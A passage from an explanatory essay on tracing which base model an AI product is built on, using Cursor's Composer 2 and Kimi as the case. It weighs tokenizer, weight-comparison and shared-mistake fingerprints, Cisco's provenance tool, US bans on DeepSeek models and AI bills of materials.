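If an unrelated tokenizer gave the same token count as Kimi's for 40% of such strings, and the matches were independent, its chance of matching on all of ten strings would be 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. But a developer can adopt another company's tokenizer and train its own model from scratch. A match is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but it is weaker evidence of shared weights than of a shared tokenizer.

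Someone who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Cisco, the networking company, published a free tool for this in 2026. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* compares the tool to a DNA test and explains that it examines weights because anyone can fake a model's documentation or delete details from its metadata. According to SC Media, the tool first compares the models' architecture, which settles many cases. It then computes five measures from the weights, such as how closely corresponding weights point in the same direction and how the weights' overall size varies from layer to layer.

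In Cisco's own test on 111 pairs of models, its tool was right 96.4% of the time, according to Particle News' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage*. It missed four related pairs, all involving extreme distillation or major changes to the model's structure. The published scores are consistent with the tool finding 52 of 56 related pairs and wrongly linking none of 55 unrelated ones.

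That is a good result, but 55 pairs without a false link are too few to rule out a false-link rate of 1% or even 5%. Cisco supplies fingerprints for about 150 base models. At a rate of 1%, comparing an unrelated model with all of them would produce about 1.5 false matches on average, so a tester should treat a single match from such a scan as a lead to check.

Cisco also reports that the tool recognised every ordinary fine-tuned model in its test. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the computing power used for the original training, so the result is weak evidence about a model that had as much further training as Composer 2. The tool also needs the model's weights, which Cursor's customers do not have.

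Shared mistakes are the remaining clue that two models are related. A tester with only ordinary access could look for them by adapting the knowledge-boundary fingerprint, which recognises a model by its answers to obscure questions. But further training can replace old mistakes with new ones, and models that learned from the same web pages, or from each other's answers, can make the same mistakes without sharing weights.

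| Clue | What the tester needs | After heavy retraining | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal identifier | An API reply or log that exposes it | Unaffected, unless the company renames it | The company can write anything there |
| Tokenizer | Token counts for chosen texts | Usually survives | Unrelated models can use the same one |
| Weights | Files for both models | Survives ordinary fine-tuning; can fail after structural changes | Misses what a model learned from another's answers |
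| Shared mistakes | Hundreds of queries to both models | Probably fades | Common training data produces common errors |

A better test of these clues would use models whose ancestry is already on record. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a paper on Cisco's tool, does this with Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia documents which of them it built on Qwen's weights, which on Meta's Llama and which on its own. If ancestry stays detectable, the Qwen-based models should look more like Qwen than the others do. The paper compares Cisco's analysis of the weights with VAIL, a separate method that examines only behaviour.

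To find out what a buyer could learn, researchers would also have to vary the amount of retraining. They could take a small open model, train copies of it further with 1%, 10%, 100% and 300% of the computing power used to train the original, and put each copy in a product with its own hidden instructions. The trial would need decoys, such as an unrelated model with the same tokenizer and one trained only on the first model's answers. Some of the teams trying to identify the models would get the finished product, some the API with its token counts, and some the weights. The results would show how much retraining makes each clue stop working, though a small model might not behave like one of Kimi's size.

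### Bans that depend on a model's origin

Some buyers already have a legal duty to know what is inside their products. On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products that use its models. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the department published the order in October. An agency can easily find an app called DeepSeek, but to find DeepSeek's models in a product with another name, it has to rely on the supplier or on tests like those above.

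The order also encourages agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their systems until they have removed the products. Monitoring could reveal an app that sends prompts to servers in China, but it would not reveal a product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server, because that product sends nothing to China.

Agencies also need to know what "built on" means. Cisco points out that the industry has no consistent definition of when one model derives from another, so one reviewer can label two models related while another calls them independent. Suppose an American company trains Meta's Llama on a million answers written by DeepSeek. Comparing weights would link the product to Llama, comparing mistakes might link it to DeepSeek, and both results would be correct. Officials would have to decide which kind of inheritance they object to, based on what worries them. If they were worried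 about a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights, they would clear this product, but if they were worried about political slant, they might not.

The committees claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models by distillation. If they are right, some Chinese models are also partly derived from American ones, and the developers accused of this are unlikely to disclose it.

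The committees want to extend the ban to all models developed in China, for federal systems and for work under federal contracts. Under that rule, a contractor using Composer 2 on the day of its release could have certified in good faith that it used no Chinese models and been wrong. Whether the certification was wrong would again depend on the definition of a Chinese model, since an American company did most of the training.

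None of the committees' 12 recommendations is law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the committees' Republican chairmen will be replaced in January. The Trump administration is considering a milder measure. Sources told Reuters that companies such as Airbnb might have to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, The Straits Times). This would help customers who want to know whether a product uses a Chinese model, but not those whose product contains an outdated American model with a known fault.

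Cursor may stop using Chinese models even if no law requires it to. The company told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint.

### The AI bill of materials

The committees also recommend a standard for recording where a model came from, and an AI bill of materials. The idea comes from software, where a bill of materials lists a product's components. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging component, in December 2021, companies had to work out which of their products contained it. With a bill of materials for each product, they could have looked it up.

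In May 2026, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published minimum contents for an AI version of the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a product's components. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* describes its seven groups of entries. One identifies the models in a product and explains how each model's weights were produced. The others cover datasets, infrastructure, performance, security, the system as a whole and the SBOM itself. SPDX and CycloneDX, two established SBOM formats, already have fields for AI models, so companies would not have to invent a file format.

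The useful part of a disclosure for Composer 2 could have fit in three lines, stating that the base model was Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI, that Anysphere trained it further in March 2026, and that it was hosted through Fireworks AI. A hash of the base weights would identify the exact release.

The guidance is voluntary, and its writers say a list alone is not enough to secure a supply chain. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on software lists until July 2025, liked many of the groups but called many of them "hard to measure or even hard to define" in a way that works across organisations. A model's name and hash are among the easier entries, but "Limitations" is much harder because two honest companies could fill it in quite differently.

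Someone also has to check the list. A company that has installed ordinary software can scan the files and compare the results with the supplier's list. The hospital's assistant runs on someone else's servers, so the hospital has no files to scan. The integrator may not be able to check either. If it buys a speech recognition service and the seller doesn't mention that the service runs on Qwen, the integrator will unknowingly pass on an incomplete list. EU law gives integrators a right to some information from developers, but it doesn't give that right to the integrators' customers.

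An auditor could check many entries quickly. Cisco's tool runs on an ordinary processor and does not need the supplier's training data, so an auditor with access to the product's weights could use it to compare them with those of the declared base model. For a product that uses a closed model such as GPT-5, the host could confirm to the customer that the integrator's account sends its requests to that model. Neither check would prove that the list was complete, because a supplier could declare one model and leave out a second.

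Attestation would help less with tracing a model's ancestry than with confirming its identity, because retraining gives a model a new hash. Composer 2's hash, for example, would reveal no connection to Kimi's. A supplier could prove the connection by having a protected machine record the starting weights and every stage of training, as Schnabl and colleagues did for compression. Nobody has shown this for a training run on Cursor's scale.

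The list would also need a date and an update whenever the integrator changed models. DoorDash can stop using most of its Chinese models almost at once, so a list of its models could go out of date within a day.

### Whether to name the model at all

The Decoder suggests that Cursor didn't name Kimi because that would have meant admitting it could not build a frontier model alone. That commercial motive would be understandable, but it gives customers little reason to accept the secrecy. Security is a better argument for it, because an attacker who knows which open model a product runs on can develop attacks on a downloaded copy, much as researchers used open models to find attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

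Such secrecy may offer little protection. In the Composer 2 case, the name came out within hours. An integrator worried about attacks could tell its customers the base model's name under a confidentiality agreement and keep it off its website. A hospital could then follow safety warnings about that model, but a name shared with 50,000 business customers, roughly the number Cursor had, would soon leak.

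A programmer who tried Composer 2, liked its code and paid a tenth of the price got a good deal on the code, whichever model the product was built on. But tests on the programmer's own work would not reveal a future ban, a change in the licence or a fault that appears only when a request mentions a sensitive subject. Knowing that the underlying model is Kimi lets the programmer look up all three.

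For now, the easiest remedy is a contract clause requiring the integrator to name every model in the assistant, say who trained each one and what it was based on, and give the hospital notice before replacing any of them. The hospital could not verify this information on its own. But if a developer like Fynn later found a different name in an API reply, the integrator would have broken a written promise, whereas Cursor had only left something out of a blog post.
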